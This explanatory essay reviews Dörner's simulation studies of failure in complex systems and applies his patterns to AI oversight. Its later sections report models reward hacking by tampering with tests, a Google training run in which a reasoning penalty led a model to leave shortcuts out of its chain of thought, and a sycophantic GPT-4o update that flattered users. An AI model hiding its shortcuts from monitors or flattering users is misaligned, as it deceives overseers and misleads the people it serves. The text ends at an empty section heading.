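# Dörner's failure patterns in the Tanaland and Lohhausen simulations, and which of them recur in overseeing AI operations

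## The two simulations and what their participants had to do

Dietrich Dörner is a German psychologist who studies how people fail at managing complicated systems. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues at the University of Giessen built computer simulations of an African region called Tanaland and a small German town called Lohhausen, and put students in charge of them. Almost everyone who governed Tanaland ruined it. Lohhausen did well under some participants and badly under others. Dörner described recurring mistakes in what the participants asked, planned and decided. His popular book *Die Logik des Misslingens* (*The Logic of Failure*) made them known well beyond psychology.

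Like Dörner's participants, people who run or audit work done mainly by AI systems are responsible for something with many linked parts that keeps changing while they look at it. How far the failure patterns he found apply to them depends partly on what his participants had to do, and that task was in some ways strange.

### What makes a microworld hard

Psychologists call a simulation of this kind a microworld. A participant tries to manage a town, region or firm that exists only in a computer, while researchers record the decisions. Dörner and Güss (2022) describe the usual routine in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*. The participant reads the instructions, takes on a role, looks for information, plans and decides. The program calculates the consequences, some events happen regardless of these decisions, and the participant starts again from the changed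 situation.

Psychologists had long studied problem solving with chess or the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs. Buchner (1995) recounts in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* that critics found such tasks too simple, transparent and static to represent political or economic problems, which led to the use of simulations. Dörner gave a more practical reason in a Berlin lecture of January 1983, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting under uncertainty and complexity"). He said that politicians and managers do not much like having psychologists watch them work, and that their biographies have gaps and distortions. He added that newspapers' letters pages are full of people who believe they could do better if given the chance, so his group let people try in simulations.

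Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, list five features that make a system of this sort difficult: many variables, links between them, change over time, hidden states and conflicting goals. Funke had earlier given an everyday example of each in a handbook chapter, *Komplexes Problemlösen* (2004). A printer has far more parts than a ballpoint pen, so anyone who wants to understand it has to simplify. A printer with 100 parts is also harder to understand than a jigsaw puzzle with 100 pieces, because the printer's parts act on one another and a change to one may have side effects elsewhere. For change over time, Funke uses the slow rise in sea level, which at first hardly affects Western countries but will flood the low islands of Micronesia, so people have to forecast as well as observe. The commander of a disaster response has to act before all the information is available,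 and so has to look for it systematically. A health reform that saves money may keep poor patients from care they need, so somebody has to set priorities.

Funke argues that two of the five features, links and change over time, distinguish complex problems from simple ones, which can also have hidden information or several goals. Dörner's book lists complexity, dynamics and hidden states, and adds ignorance and mistaken hypotheses. The last two place some of the difficulty in the person, since the same town is harder to govern for a mayor with a wrong idea of how it works.

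### Tanaland

Dörner and his colleague Franz Reither reported the Tanaland study first, in *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen* (1978) ("On problem solving in very complex domains of reality"). Twelve students with a mean IQ of 122 acted as advisers to the region and had to improve the lives of its inhabitants. Some of the inhabitants farmed, and others, called the Moros, herded animals. The simulation had just over 50 variables, far fewer than Lohhausen had later.

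The advisers had wide freedom to act in Tanaland. *Sim City* (2022), a post on the blog Leadership Reverie that retells Dörner's book, lists some of what they could do: fertilise the fields and orchards, irrigate, build dams, roads and power plants, and improve medical care. They made their decisions at six planning sessions spread over ten simulated years. At each session they could review the situation and cancel or change earlier orders, but the sessions were on average about twenty simulated months apart.

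The region was stable when the students took over, and almost all of them wrecked it. In one typical run, a student improved medical care and increased the food supply. Both measures worked at first, and people lived longer and more children were born. But the food supply grew by roughly the same amount each year, while the population grew in proportion to its size. The population was therefore bound to outgrow the food supply eventually, and when it did, famine followed.

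The participants were intelligent by ordinary measures, so a lack of intelligence is a poor explanation for what they did. The system was in balance at the start, so advisers who did nothing would presumably have done less harm than the participants did with measures that looked sensible. The study shows that able people can go wrong in this way, but it had only 12 participants and one simulated region, which may have had unusual difficulties, so it cannot show how often they would do so elsewhere.

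### Lohhausen

The second study was far larger, with 48 participants who each served as mayor of Lohhausen for ten simulated years, with powers that no real mayor has. The town owned a watch factory, its biggest employer, and had a bank, shops, schools, doctors and several kinds of housing. Buchner puts the number of variables at more than 2,000, most of them closely connected.

Much of what is known about the inner workings of Lohhausen comes from the experimenters' own manual. Funke (2010) explains in his foreword to *Lohhausen* that he asked Dörner for the program in 1984, when he was a doctoral student at Trier, and received it on paper with the operating instructions. His university's mainframe could not run it. Some 25 years later he found the sheets and had them typed out. One table in the program has a row for each of 18 occupational groups, from factory managers and unskilled workers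 to doctors, police and shop assistants. For each group the program tracked 28 things, including jobs, wages, experience, savings, rent, satisfaction and how many people were moving away. That makes about 500 values, in addition to those for the factory's stocks and the town's finances.

A mayor could change only some of these values directly. He or she could set wages, working hours, pensions and unemployment benefit, but satisfaction and migration changed only as a result of other things. At the factory, the mayor could adjust the price of a watch, but could not directly change production, sales or customer complaints.

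Participants saw none of these tables. They sat with an experimenter, asked questions and announced decisions in ordinary language. According to Buchner, the experimenters tried to answer each question at the level of generality at which it was asked. The experimenter then turned each decision into a row of numbers. If a mayor wanted to fix the wage of unskilled workers at 1,800 marks, for example, the experimenter entered table 1, row 6, column 109 and the figure 1,800. The wage was actually in column 9, and adding 100 to the column number made the program set the wage to 1,800 marks instead of raising it by that amount.

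Measures had prices and delays, and the delays varied widely. At the bank, new interest rates took effect immediately, a new desk for a clerk cost 10,000 marks and took half a year, and an extension to the building took a year. A mayor could also commission a report on the bank from a consultancy named "pro profit" for 500,000 marks, which took six months. In its letter, the firm recommended higher pay for the bank's managers, lower interest for savers and more money for short-term speculation. This advice was for the bank, and the mayor had to notice that following it might leave the rest of the town worse off.

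The program also accepted standing orders with conditions. In one example from the manual, the town pays the watch factory 100,000 marks a month whenever the factory's capital falls below minus seven million, and stops once the capital recovers. Another command halted the simulation when a value crossed a set limit, such as a 5 percent drop in the bank's profit from one month to the next. In principle, participants could have automated much of their monitoring if they had thought to ask for it.

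The goal was deliberately vague. The experimenters told participants only to make sure that the town would prosper in the future. They also gave them a long list of serious and trivial problems, including high youth unemployment, a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and poor transport links to the surrounding area. They did not list possible decisions. Dörner thought the vague goal was realistic, because people in complex situations usually start with a comparative, such as making a suburb "more liveable" or traffic flow "better". He took this as a sign that they do not yet know exactly what they want. Each new mayor therefore first had to decide what prospering would mean.

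Sources disagree about how long this took. Buchner gives eight two-hour sessions, or sixteen hours in total, while Dörner and Funke write that the simulation condensed ten years into ten hours. The number of sessions seems reliable, since Dörner's graphs from 1983 run from session one to session eight, but a total of ten hours would make each session only 75 minutes long. Buchner's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific, and "ten years in ten hours" sounds like a convenient round figure. Either way, the mayors had much more time than participants in most later microworlds, and they could think things over between sessions.

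### Konrad and Marcus

Dörner began the results in his Berlin lecture with two participants, code-named Konrad and Marcus. Konrad was his example of a successful mayor and Marcus of an unsuccessful one, though both had started with the same town, powers and unclear instruction. For each he plotted five quantities over the 120 months: capital, the inhabitants' satisfaction, production, the number of people looking for a home and the number without work.

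Dörner's team taped the sessions and counted what participants said and did to see what separated people like Konrad from people like Marcus. At the beginning, good and poor mayors asked questions in much the same way. Later the good ones asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also tended to repeat the answers to themselves more than the poor mayors did. When told that 353 apprentices had no training place, for example, a good mayor would say something like "so, 353 school leavers without a place" before going on.

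Successful mayors also made more decisions than unsuccessful ones, both in total and for each goal, which may surprise readers who took the lesson of Tanaland to be "do less". They combined a main measure with supporting ones, so a plan to end the housing shortage, for instance, would include ways of financing the construction. Unsuccessful mayors took largely unrelated measures and scattered their decisions over the session, whereas successful mayors concentrated theirs at the end, after they had thought. Successful mayors also stopped more often to consider whether their way of working was any good.

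Dörner reports that participants who did poorly were significantly more likely to become aggressive or look for a way out. In his simulations, some people responded to a fall in factory output by threatening workers with execution for "sabotage", and others began to forget their appointments with the experimenter.

All these contrasts come from comparing extremely good participants with extremely bad ones, which Dörner told his audience he did to make things vivid. The comparison gives a fair picture of how far apart two mayors can be, but it leaves out the middle of the 48 participants, where most people presumably were. A habit that clearly separates the best from the worst may do little to distinguish the people in between, so Konrad and Marcus are best read as illustrations.

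Dörner also said that neither intelligence nor education nor a background in science or the humanities explained who did well, though other researchers later disputed this. Dörner's claim became so famous that it drew attention away from the training experiment that was also part of Lohhausen. Different participants received different preparation, but the effects were much less striking.

### The later simulations, and a common mix-up

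Dörner and others later built more microworlds, and Dörner and Güss drew their examples for the catalogue from three of them. In MORO, the participant is a development worker among about 500 semi-nomads who live on millet and cattle at the southern edge of the Sahel. Adding cattle and wells looks like progress for years, until the pasture or the groundwater gives out. In CHOCO FINE, the participant runs a chocolate manufacturer in Vienna that makes eight products for 23 city districts, and the main difficulty is having too much information. In WINFIRE, the participant fights forest fires by moving fire engines and helicopters around a map, with hardly any time to think as the wind changes and new fires break out in unpredictable places.

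| Microworld | Participant's role | Variables | Playing time | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaland | Adviser to a region | Just over 50 | Six planning sessions | Open: improve people's lives |
| Lohhausen | Mayor | More than 2,000 | Eight sessions (10 or 16 hours) | Open: make the town prosper |
| MORO | Development worker | 65 | 1–2 hours | Open: improve living conditions |
| CHOCO FINE | Head of a firm | More than 1,000 | 1–2 hours | Clear: raise profit and market share |
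| WINFIRE | Fire commander | 30 | 15 minutes | Clear: save forest and people |

Dörner and Funke describe the early years of the field as a race towards ever larger systems, from about 20 variables to about 60 in MORO and then 2,000 in Lohhausen. This order is misleading as chronology, because the printout of the Lohhausen program that Funke received is dated November 1978, and the description of MORO that Dörner and Güss cite is from 1986.

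Popular accounts often confuse MORO with Tanaland. *Sim City*, for example, states that the Tanaland results also appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, but the paper in question, *The logic of failure* (1990), uses MORO. It is based on a talk that Dörner gave at a Royal Society meeting in June 1989. The two are easy to confuse because the paper has the same title as the English edition of Dörner's book, both simulations are set in a poor part of Africa with cattle and famines, and the herders of Tanaland have the same name as the people in MORO. The surest way to tell the simulations apart is by their set-up. Tanaland has farmers as well as herders and runs for ten years, while MORO has a single tribe and runs for twenty. The English edition of the book also renames Lohhausen "Greenvale" and makes it an English town.

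### Where the catalogue comes from

Five patterns of failure run through this work:

- *Unchecked side effects*: a person takes a measure for one purpose and pays no attention to what else it does, or in the worst case never checks what it did at all, which Dörner called ballistic action.
- *Thematic vagabonding*: a person moves from problem to problem without finishing any, usually drawn by whatever looks worst at the moment.
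- *Encapsulation*, which some translators render as encystment or entrenchment: a person stays inside one small, manageable problem while larger ones go untended.
- *Overcorrection*: a person reacts to the present reading with too strong a measure, forgets the effects that are still on their way, and then has to reverse it.
- *Failure to form hypotheses*: a person never states a testable idea of what causes what in the system, and so has nothing to check against the results.

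The neglect of side effects comes from Tanaland, where the participants' help caused the famine. Thematic vagabonding and encapsulation come from the Lohhausen recordings, and Dörner presented them together in 1983 as two ways the thinking of unsuccessful mayors went wrong. His article *On the difficulties people have in dealing with complexity* (1980) had already introduced encapsulation to English readers, and the British psychologist James Reason took the idea from it for his own account of human error.

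Weak hypotheses also appear in the early studies. Buchner, summing up those studies, mentions people who reasoned in causal chains where they needed causal nets, and who could not grasp exponential growth. Dörner and Funke add that people under pressure form more sweeping hypotheses and test them less. But some of the most concrete cases come from later work, such as a CHOCO FINE team that kept blaming weak demand for poor sales after the cause had changed. Overcorrection is harder to trace to Tanaland or Lohhausen and shows up more clearly in later research. Dörner and Funke reproduce another researcher's list of seven typical failures, which begins with acting directly on current feedback.

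By 2022 the catalogue had grown to 24 errors. Dörner and Güss compiled them by watching 75 managers in training courses work on MORO, CHOCO FINE or both, 535 students from five countries work on WINFIRE, and 114 German and American students work on MORO. These were many more people than the original studies had, and the managers had experience that the students of the 1970s lacked. Dörner and Güss compare their method to that of an ethnographer who observes and lists what people do. They say they did not measure which errors are more frequent in which situations, and the 2022 list gives no rate for any error.

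## Side effects that nobody checks

People can fail to foresee a side effect, foresee it but give it no weight, or never check what a measure did. Dörner calls the third failure acting ballistically, after the cannonball, which nobody can steer once it is fired. The three failures need different remedies. Knowing a system better helps people foresee more side effects, but it does little for someone who knows the risk and has decided that a deadline matters more. Checking the results of a measure afterwards helps in both cases.

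Dörner and Güss describe a MORO team that considered enlarging the tribe's pasture but dropped the idea because the pasture was big enough for the current herd. The team did not foresee that the herd might grow. The Chernobyl operators in 1986 are a better example of ignoring a known danger. By Dörner and Güss's account, they had to reduce the reactor to about 25 percent of capacity for some tests, and by mistake took it below 10 percent. The reactor became unstable at low power, and the rule was never to go below 20 percent. They went ahead with the tests anyway, partly because of a deadline and partly, it seems, because staff had broken safety rules before without harm. The Western nuclear industry blamed the reactor's design, so not everyone accepts that the operators' decision explains the disaster.

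It is often hard to tell whether someone overlooked a side effect or did not care about it. One WINFIRE participant let the mayor's house burn because the mayor did nothing for the people. The fire burned down the whole town and spread to the forest. Dörner and Güss conclude that the participant had not considered that the fire would spread, but a participant who had considered it and was angry enough would have given the same order. Ballistic action is easier to observe. In MORO, participants have to ask the experimenter for figures, so an observer can note whether they asked.

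### Wells, flies and grass

A MORO participant starts with a map and a three-page introduction, which mentions that the Moros have too little water and that tsetse flies, a danger to their cattle, have multiplied. The participant can spend borrowed money and take 25 measures, but gets no list of the measures, and can ask about 45 of the variables.

One team acted on the introduction at once, without discussing goals or strategy. It drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. At first the measures worked, and with more water and fewer flies, the herd grew. But eventually the larger herd ate the grass faster than it could grow back, until the vegetation could not recover. Without pasture, cattle starve and the Moros lose much of their food. Heavy use of the wells can also cause a disaster by lowering the groundwater.

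Thirst and disease had presumably kept the herd small enough for the pasture to feed. The team treated them as two separate problems and solved both, which removed the limits on the herd.

An invented example shows why the damage comes late and then fast. Suppose the pasture grows enough grass each year for 4,000 cattle, and a herd of 3,000 begins to grow by 10 percent a year. After three years there are 3,993 cattle, all with enough to eat. After four years there are 4,392, and the pasture is short of grass for 392 of them. The hungry animals eat the plants down to the roots, so the next year's grass feeds only, say, 3,600. If the herd has kept growing, it now numbers 4,831, and the shortage has tripled in a year to 1,231.

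For the first three years, anyone who counted the cattle would have seen only success. Checking only the intended effect would mislead participants here, because the growth of the herd is both the success and the cause of the damage. They could ask about the pasture, but they have no obvious reason to while things are going well. The experimenter reads out the program's alarm messages, but these come only once the situation has become considerably worse, which may be too late for a pasture that cannot recover.

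The famine in Tanaland came about in much the same way, with population growth as the side effect. This was perhaps even harder to recognise as a problem, since an adviser who wants people to live longer will be pleased to see more of them. The simulation didn't force the advisers to act ballistically. They could cancel earlier orders at every planning session, but the early results gave them little reason to do so.

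The designers built the overgrazing chain into the program, and the real Sahel may work differently. *Misunderstandings of Sahelian land use ecology* argues that the conventional view of grazing damage there comes more from unsuitable ecological models, development agendas and state interests than from good science. MORO is therefore evidence that people overlook a link in a model, but not evidence about what wells do to African pastures. A participant could fail at it while holding a view of grazing that some specialists would defend.

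### The campaign to change eating habits

Dörner and Güss's example of ballistic action is a MORO team that tried to change what the Moros ate. The team planned a detailed campaign and spent a lot of money on it, some of it on nutrition specialists. It did not check the results in the next simulated year because it had turned to other problems. The campaign had a large effect. The Moros were eating less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle.

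In this case the effect nobody checked was a good one. Ballistic action, or acting without checking the results, is a fault in how people work whatever the outcome, and it can make them miss an opportunity as easily as a disaster. A missed opportunity can also contribute to a disaster. Cattle that nobody eats or sells go on grazing, so an unnoticed fall in beef consumption could bring the herd closer to the limit of its pasture.

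Dörner and Güss suggest that people avoid looking because discovering that they had failed would hurt their feeling of competence. That may be true in general, but this team would have discovered a success, and it may have just been busy. One anecdote isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Participants have an hour or two to cover twenty simulated years, so they cannot follow up every measure. Leaving one unchecked may be reasonable if it is cheap, familiar and easy to reverse. But the eating campaign was expensive and its effect uncertain, and participants could have checked it by asking the experimenter one or two questions.

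### Error or bad luck

Once people know how a disaster happened, they usually think somebody should have foreseen it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Dörner and Güss give it as one reason for studying simulations instead of real accidents. They also accept that a sound decision can end badly. Their example is someone who takes up jogging to protect their heart, steps into a hole and needs foot surgery.

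This example is fairly easy, because everybody knows that joggers sometimes get hurt. The jogger could weigh a small risk of injury against a benefit to the heart and still decide to run. Chlorofluorocarbons are a harder case. Chemists introduced these refrigerants around 1930 because they neither burned nor poisoned people, unlike several of the gases then in use. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. No reasonable person could have predicted this in 1930, when much of the relevant chemistry was unknown, so the failure to foresee it was bad luck.

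Manufacturers may still have made mistakes in the next forty years. They were releasing growing amounts of a gas valued mainly because it hardly reacted with anything, and they could have asked where it all went without knowing anything about ozone. How early they should have asked is debatable, since traces of a gas in the atmosphere were difficult to measure for much of that time. After 1974 they had a specific warning, and anyone who ignored it was disregarding a known risk.

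People who could not have predicted a side effect can be excused for not foreseeing it, but not for never looking. If anything, being unable to predict it gave them more reason to look. It is reasonable to call the neglect an error if the person, with the information available at the time, could have thought of this kind of effect or found it with an effort that was small compared with what was at stake, and to call it bad luck otherwise.

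By this test, the team that drilled the wells made an error, because everybody knows that cattle eat grass and asking about the pasture would have taken almost no effort. Many cases are less clear, and simulations do not remove hindsight entirely. Dörner and Güss knew how MORO worked when they judged their participants' actions, so they also knew which of the 45 available figures would matter.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

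AI developers train many of their models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes learn to earn the score by a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests their code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text, known as the chain of thought, to detect shortcuts. OpenAI reported that, in an experiment with coding tasks, an automated monitor that could read the reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

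In October 2026 Google reported accidentally interfering with this source of information when, during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. The details are in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

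During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. Anyone who watched only the first number would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent and the model mentioned the other 89. If the total grew by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned. The number of silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only a tenth. This calculation is rough because the 26 percent refers to typical features of shortcuts, not a direct count. Still, it suggests that the real change was much smaller than the fall in suspicious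 words made it appear.

In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as much throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise, since models also discover new shortcuts during ordinary training, as OpenAI's did in the coding experiment.

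Google found the effect by comparing the solutions from an existing run with the reasoning. The solutions were a second measure that did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. This check was the opposite of ballistic action, although it came after the run.

The effect was foreseeable, because OpenAI had already shown that a model can learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if training rewards reasoning that looks good. OpenAI also had a policy against such training. Google made a more basic mistake by not checking what the penalty acted on. Nobody had decided to penalise the reasoning, so nobody had an occasion to weigh the consequences.

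*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports the same accident at OpenAI. A new automated system found that chains of thought (CoT) had been graded during the reinforcement learning (RL) of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So the accident does not always cause visible damage, and one small run at Google is a poor guide to how much damage is typical.

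Redwood was more critical of another developer in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It argued that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well a model behaves, because people may miss bad behaviour or mistake it for an innocent error. It added that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its published case for safety, which limits the harm. A penalty on written reasoning can spoil the text that overseers would read to find out what the penalty did. This kind of side effect has no counterpart in MORO, where overgrazing destroys the pasture but a participant who asks about the pasture still gets a true answer.

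### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

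Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

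Test users' approval was a poor guide for the same reason as the number of cattle in MORO. People often like an assistant that agrees with them, so flattery can raise the score. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the affair, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy praise on the first day but distrust it after a week or, worse, come to depend on it, and a short test cannot show which will happen.

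In the end, users exposed the problem by complaining that the updated model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts. By late on the Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI was already changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, as a stopgap until it could restore the old version. OpenAI noticed what its measure had done and reversed it, so this was not ballistic action.

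The failure came earlier, in the tests that decided the release. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but those tests did not cover it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to those impressions.

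Hindsight may make this criticism too easy. A few testers had a vague feeling that the model was slightly off, but two sets of figures looked good. A company that stopped a release whenever a tester had such a feeling might release very little, and nobody has published how often these feelings turn out to be unfounded. The missing evaluation is harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the risk and could have tested for it before the release, with little effort for a product that 500 million people used every week.

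OpenAI wrote in its first account that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects", and promised to let more users test models before release and to widen its evaluations beyond sycophancy. New evaluations should catch a repeat of this problem, but nobody can write a test for an effect that nobody has thought of. The only warning of such an effect before release may be a tester's feeling that something is off.

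## Thematic vagabonding and encapsulation: jumping between problems and getting stuck in one

A mayor who checks the result of every measure can still govern badly by working on the wrong problem or leaving the right one too soon. In Lohhausen, Dörner saw both encapsulation, where people get stuck in a small problem, and thematic vagabonding, where they jump from one problem to the next. In both cases, people choose what to do next on some basis other than importance.

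The German terms are *thematisches Vagabundieren* and *Einkapselung*. Schaub, in *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen* ("Disturbances and errors in thinking and problem solving"), describes vagabonding as switching quickly between problem areas, starting many things and finishing none. This activity makes people look competent to themselves and others. People who encapsulate choose tasks by their chance of success, and no longer by their importance or urgency.

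"Thematic vagabonding" has become the usual English term, but *Einkapselung* has several translations. Dörner and Güss write "encystment" when they discuss Reason's work and "entrenchment" for an error in their own catalogue. Johnson, in *GEMS*, a teaching slide on human error, uses "encysting" and explains it as short-sighted attention to small details. "Entrenchment" is the most confusing translation because Schaub also describes a *dogmatische Verschanzung*, literally a dogmatic entrenchment, in which people defend a mistaken picture of the world instead of correcting it. This differs from *Einkapselung* because someone stuck in a small problem can still be open to evidence about it.

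Dörner and Güss do not list thematic vagabonding separately among their 24 errors, so Lohhausen is still the main place to look for evidence of it.

### How Dörner measured switching

Dörner's team measured how each mayor divided decisions among the areas of town life in each session, then correlated that distribution with the next session's. A correlation near 1 means that the mayor kept the same priorities, while one near 0 means that the priorities in one session don't predict those in the next.

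Suppose a mayor makes ten decisions in the first session: 5 about housing, 3 about the factory, 1 about schools, 1 about the bank and 0 about leisure. If the numbers in the second session, in the same order, are 4, 4, 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between the two sessions is 0.87. If they are 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2, the correlation is zero.

Dörner reported relatively high correlations for the good participants, who changed their areas of decision only moderately, and low ones for the poor participants. He read the low correlations as constant switching without clear priorities, and blamed the poor participants for not working out what they wanted.

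Low correlations can have causes other than thematic vagabonding. A mayor who ends the housing shortage in the third session should turn to something else in the fourth. Poor mayors also made fewer decisions, and a spread based on five decisions will vary more by chance than one based on twenty, even if the mayor's priorities stay the same. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the smaller number of decisions.

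A high correlation isn't always a good sign either. A mayor who devoted every decision in every session to the swimming pool would score 1, so the measure can detect vagabonding but can't distinguish encapsulation from steadiness.

Dörner's second measure distinguished these better. He diagrammed an hour of thinking by a good and a poor participant. A horizontal line shows how long the participant stayed with a theme, steps branching off it show how far he or she went into detail, and marks show each return to the original theme. The good participant stayed with one theme for fairly long stretches and came back to it after going into detail. The poor one changed themes quickly. Dörner said such a person either roams from theme to theme or shuts himself in with details.

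He called these two participants prototypes, and did not say how many of the poor mayors kept switching between problems and how many got stuck in one. The split matters because he also found that poor mayors worked on fewer areas at once than good ones, which seems to conflict with constant switching. Both findings could be true of a mayor who, for example, dealt with housing and the bank in one session and with schools and the pool in the next. Or the poor group may have included some mayors who kept switching and others who rarely did.

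The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute over whether switching ruined the towns or mayors of failing towns simply had more urgent problems to deal with.

### The repair service

When they had no clear goal, the mayors who performed poorly followed what Dörner called the *Reparaturdienstprinzip*, or repair service principle. They took up whichever fault was most conspicuous and dropped it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. Like repair technicians answering calls, they responded to faults without deciding what the town should be like.

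Schaub distinguishes repair-service behavior, in which people pick the problem that "shouts" loudest, from vagabonding in a narrower sense. These vagabonds pick a task that looks manageable, find it harder than expected and move on to another that looks manageable. An observer could tell the two patterns apart by whether a new alarm or a setback came just before the switch. The distinction matters because fewer alarms would help only the people who chase them.

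Conspicuous problems are often not the important ones. New mayors of Lohhausen received a list that included both the pool's missing tiles and high youth unemployment. Any visitor can see the missing tiles, but a mayor finds out how many school leavers have no training place only by asking. In MORO, the team that drilled wells and sprayed insecticide had taken both problems from the introduction, in which nobody complained about the grass.

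Schaub points out that people often fail to notice that their goals conflict, so that solving one problem creates another. Someone who then rushes to each new problem will have plenty to do until the simulation ends, and may feel useful throughout.

Going to the worst trouble first is sometimes right, as it usually is for a fire commander. Schaub warns that every error on his list could be sensible in some situation. He lists "muddling through", the political scientist Charles Lindblom's name for proceeding in small steps without an overall plan, as a typical planning error, though he also sets out Lindblom's case that people can't do much better. Dörner and Güss recommend it for CHOCO FINE, because a newcomer can learn about the seasons and the competitors only by watching them. Someone who takes small steps and learns from each result works quite differently from a mayor who chases complaints,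 but their decisions might look much the same on a list.

### Half the time gone, and a fire commander with one fire

Dörner's lecture mentions encapsulation only in general terms, without a detailed case from Tanaland or Lohhausen. Dörner and Güss give fuller examples from the later simulations.

Some groups in MORO had three hours to manage 24 simulated months and took 90 minutes to make and carry out their first decision. That left them less than four minutes per month, down from seven and a half. Participants in CHOCO FINE did something similar when they copied out tables and began to calculate. With eight products and 23 districts, a full breakdown of one month's sales has 184 figures. Dörner and Güss think it is enough to know where the chocolate sells best and worst, and then look at the customers there.

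Dörner and Güss give several reasons against long preparation. Nobody can collect all the information about a complex system, and most of it is irrelevant to deciding what to do. What happens next also depends on earlier developments, and participants start with no data about these. Dörner and Güss suspect that people keep collecting information anyway because it feels important and carries no risk of failure.

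It is debatable whether these groups were encapsulated. They would not stop gathering information, but as far as one can tell, they were trying to understand the Moros' whole situation, not just a small corner of it. Thinking before deciding was also a strength in Lohhausen, where the good mayors saved their decisions for the end of a session. But those mayors had eight sessions and saw the effects of their first decisions before they made the next ones. The MORO groups used up half their time without seeing any results of their own.

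The second example fits the definition better. A WINFIRE participant said he would deal with one fire first. He sent trucks and helicopters to it and had trees cut down. Meanwhile, two other fires started and spread quickly towards nearby towns, and one of them grew too big for his units to control.

Concentrating on one fire can be reasonable. The commander has only a few units, some small fires go out without help, and dividing the units among three fires might mean failing to control any of them. The participant's mistake was to keep concentrating on one fire after it was clear that the other two were not going out.

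Dörner and Güss think the participant probably saw the other fires, since fires on the screen are bright yellow and red on dark green. They suggest that he stayed with a fire he could control because success there protected his feeling of competence. However, people absorbed in a task often miss conspicuous things, so the colours don't prove that he noticed the other fires. WINFIRE participants had to think aloud, and a remark about those fires would have been better evidence, but the only remark of his that Dörner and Güss quote is his announcement about the first fire.

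### Telling the patterns from good work

Many of the best mayors would seem to be vagabonding if judged by how often they switched problems, because working on many fronts requires moving between them. They would also seem encapsulated if judged by depth, because their questions became more detailed as the sessions went on. *Behind Human Error*, a book about people who work in settings such as flight decks and operating rooms, describes the same difficulty with interruptions. Some are distractions and others are critical signs that new information has arrived, so ignoring every interruption would be as bad as following them all.

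A person who leaves a problem may have solved it, handed it to someone else or put it aside until a certain date, so it helps to follow what happens to the problem afterwards. A mayor who orders new flats and turns to the schools while the builders are at work has abandoned housing only if he or she never asks about the flats again. How soon the mayor should ask depends on how long the measure takes. A new desk at the bank in Lohhausen took half a year, so a mayor could leave it alone for five months without neglecting it.

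The person's reason for switching also helps in judging the switch. A good reason compares the new problem with the old one, for instance that the factory is losing money every month while the pool can wait until spring. "They were complaining" and "I was getting nowhere" each mention only one of the problems. One can also ask someone who stays with a problem what would make them leave it. A fire commander might answer that he would move half his units if another fire came within a certain distance of a town. Answers given at the time are better evidence, because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

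Finally, an observer can check the areas that the person is not working on. Schaub calls monitoring matters that seem unrelated to one's current focus *Hintergrundkontrolle*, or background monitoring. He adds that dangerous developments sometimes come as a surprise even though they were foreseeable. The observer needs to find out whether the person knows how things stand in these areas and whether they are getting worse. Software can do some of this monitoring. The Lohhausen program could halt the simulation when a value crossed a set limit, and a mayor who had arranged this could reasonably have concentrated on the factory for a whole session.

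On this evidence, the WINFIRE commander was encapsulated, whether or not he noticed the other fires, because they were growing and he had made no arrangement for them. The 90-minute groups are a milder case. The simulated months presumably did not pass while they talked, so nothing in the Sahel got worse, but they neglected their own remaining time. The MORO team that never checked its campaign on eating habits did leave that problem unfinished to work on others, but one such switch is hardly enough to show thematic vagabonding.

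### One developer, several agents

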